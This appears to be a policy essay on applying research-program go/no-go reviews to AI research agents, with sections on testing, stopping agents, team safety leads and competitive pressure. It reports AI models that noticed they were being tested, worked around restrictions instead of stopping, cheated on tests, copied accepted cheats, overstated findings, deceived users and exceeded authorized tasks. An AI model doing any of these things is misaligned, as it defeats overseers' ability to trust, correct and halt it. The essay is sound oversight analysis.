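The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and had a judge decide whether awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Physical tests have an advantage here, because a battery performs the same way whether or not its designer knew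 it would be tested.

Independence matters because the people who run agents also have reasons to oversell. In September, OpenAI changed the error rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours of announcing the model, Fortune (2026) found by comparing archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI said its corrections gave the best estimate of the model's performance, and it also lowered the rate for an older model. The correction may have been sound, but readers had to take both numbers on trust.

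An outside tester can find flaws that the developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a review of the model's safeguards against biological misuse, which have several layers. With the outer layer switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused a set of requests that it should have refused. Before release, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The outer layer had worked throughout, so the flaw probably did not put the public at risk.

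Outside judgment is also useful after a model has done well on standard tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A funder deciding whether to extend an agent's work would learn more from a trial like this than from the model's rank.

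### Will an agent stop when told?

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

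In these cases, the agent mistakenly treated a limit as a problem to solve on the way to its goal. A no-go decision is also a limit between an agent and its goal, so an agent could make a similar mistake there. But the cases don't show that Claude would defy a reviewer's decision, because working around a restriction during a task is different from refusing to end the task.

Human researchers also dislike being stopped. A team that expects to lose its funding may appeal, write to a member of Congress or persuade the program manager to revise a milestone, as often happened at ARPA-E. This can badly weaken a review, but someone outside the team still makes the decision. A university doesn't usually keep spending government money after the government ends the funding, partly because the bank would not pay and the dispute would go to court.

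If agents' access expired on the review date, they would be in a similar position, whether or not they agreed to it. The person who makes the go/no-go decision should also be able to cancel every copy's access without having to ask the agent which copies exist.

Testing the agent's character is a weaker protection than giving it access that expires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a clarification added six days after publication, warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. An agent that stopped in a hundred trials might have known it was being tested. Expiring access would still work if the agent later failed to stop, as long as it could not renew the access itself.

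Software can't stop an agent from lobbying for an extension, however. Within seconds of failing, an agent can write a persuasive case for two more weeks, and it can write another if the first is rejected. A human team would eventually tire or worry about annoying the manager. A sensible rule would have the reviewer record whether the result met the target before reading the agent's case. The agent may have good reasons for an extension, but they shouldn't affect the reviewer's view of whether the agent passed.

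It also helps to make stopping an acceptable result. Vaid's agents had explicit permission to give up, and few cheated when they worked alone. An agent that is only allowed to submit a successful paper has more reason to write one even when the research fails, and agents in other tests have overstated their findings.

### One agent whose job is to object

Agents working in teams may also leave the checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of Claude models with single agents on software and consulting tasks, and found that the teams behaved less safely than the same models did alone. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

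Letting the agents talk in a group or criticize one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as the safety lead did, and so did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the whole team. An ARPA program is similar in that many people may notice a project is failing, but one program manager has the duty to recommend stopping it.

Vaid's results seem to conflict with this, since messages in a team chat reduced cheating in his experiments. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent's warning, 12 did, and after a second, only 2. But a script supplied these warnings, which named the faulty test and repeated the rule. In an ordinary group chat, nobody has to write such a message. A safety lead could write one, although neither study tested a safety lead together with such warnings.

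Warnings work better before the record shows that a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted. A safety lead who reads the work only at the end of a phase may therefore be too late to stop a cheat from spreading, even if the final review catches it. Withdrawing the approval later only partly helps. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

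An AI safety lead must also be able to judge what it reads, and it may share its teammates' blind spots. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so they can't say whether a lead from another company would do better or other models would respond to a lead in the same way. A person could take the role in a small team, but in a network of hundreds of agents they would probably have to rely on AI leads to decide what deserved attention.

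### Would competitors keep the reviews?

An organization racing against competitors may be reluctant to spend time on reviews. Suppose two companies use agents that finish a phase of research in four weeks. One company spends two weeks reviewing each phase, while the other starts the next phase immediately. In a year, the first completes eight or nine phases and the second completes 13.

The second company may not be ahead. If two in five of its phases rest on a false result and have to be thrown away, it has about eight useful ones. A company has its own reasons to keep a review that catches such errors, because they set back its own work. Competition threatens reviews much more when they mainly protect other people, such as a check that agents stayed within their permissions. These reviews take just as long, and a rival that skips them keeps its lead.

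Reviews can be faster than in this example. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Because the testers worked while the company was preparing the launch, the review may have added little delay. An agency could similarly let research agents continue cheap work during a review and withhold approval only for expensive or risky steps. However, reviewers may then feel obliged to approve work that has already advanced.

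At least one recent no-go decision held under competition. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

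This decision meets all three conditions better than many of ARPA-E's did. OpenAI could tell that the model had failed, the model had not managed to hide the failure, and OpenAI did not release it, even while competitors were releasing their own models. The standard may not have been high enough, though. Mowshowitz considers the successor misaligned too, so a model can pass a gate and still disappoint its users.

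The case only partly applies to research agents. OpenAI made a single decision about a product the public expected, and senior people had time to consider it. A company running research agents would make many smaller decisions that outsiders would never see. OpenAI also didn't need the model's cooperation to shelve it, since people control the release. An agent mid-project has accounts, running experiments and perhaps copies of itself, and somebody has to shut all of them down.

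The decision also conflicted less with OpenAI's commercial interests than it might seem. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and withholding it for a month or two could protect the company's reputation. It would be harder to stop an agent that kept producing valuable discoveries while breaking its limits. We can't infer from GPT-6.1 Astra whether a company would do so when a rival had a similar agent.

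Some people doing this work evidently don't want to leave the matter to each company. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but no chief executive did. A shared rule would remove much of the penalty for reviewing carefully, as long as each company could verify that the others were following it.

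An ARPA agency can require a review from every team it funds, because a team that refuses gets no money for the next phase. Companies that develop AI raise most of their money elsewhere, and their investors may be the people most eager to skip the review.
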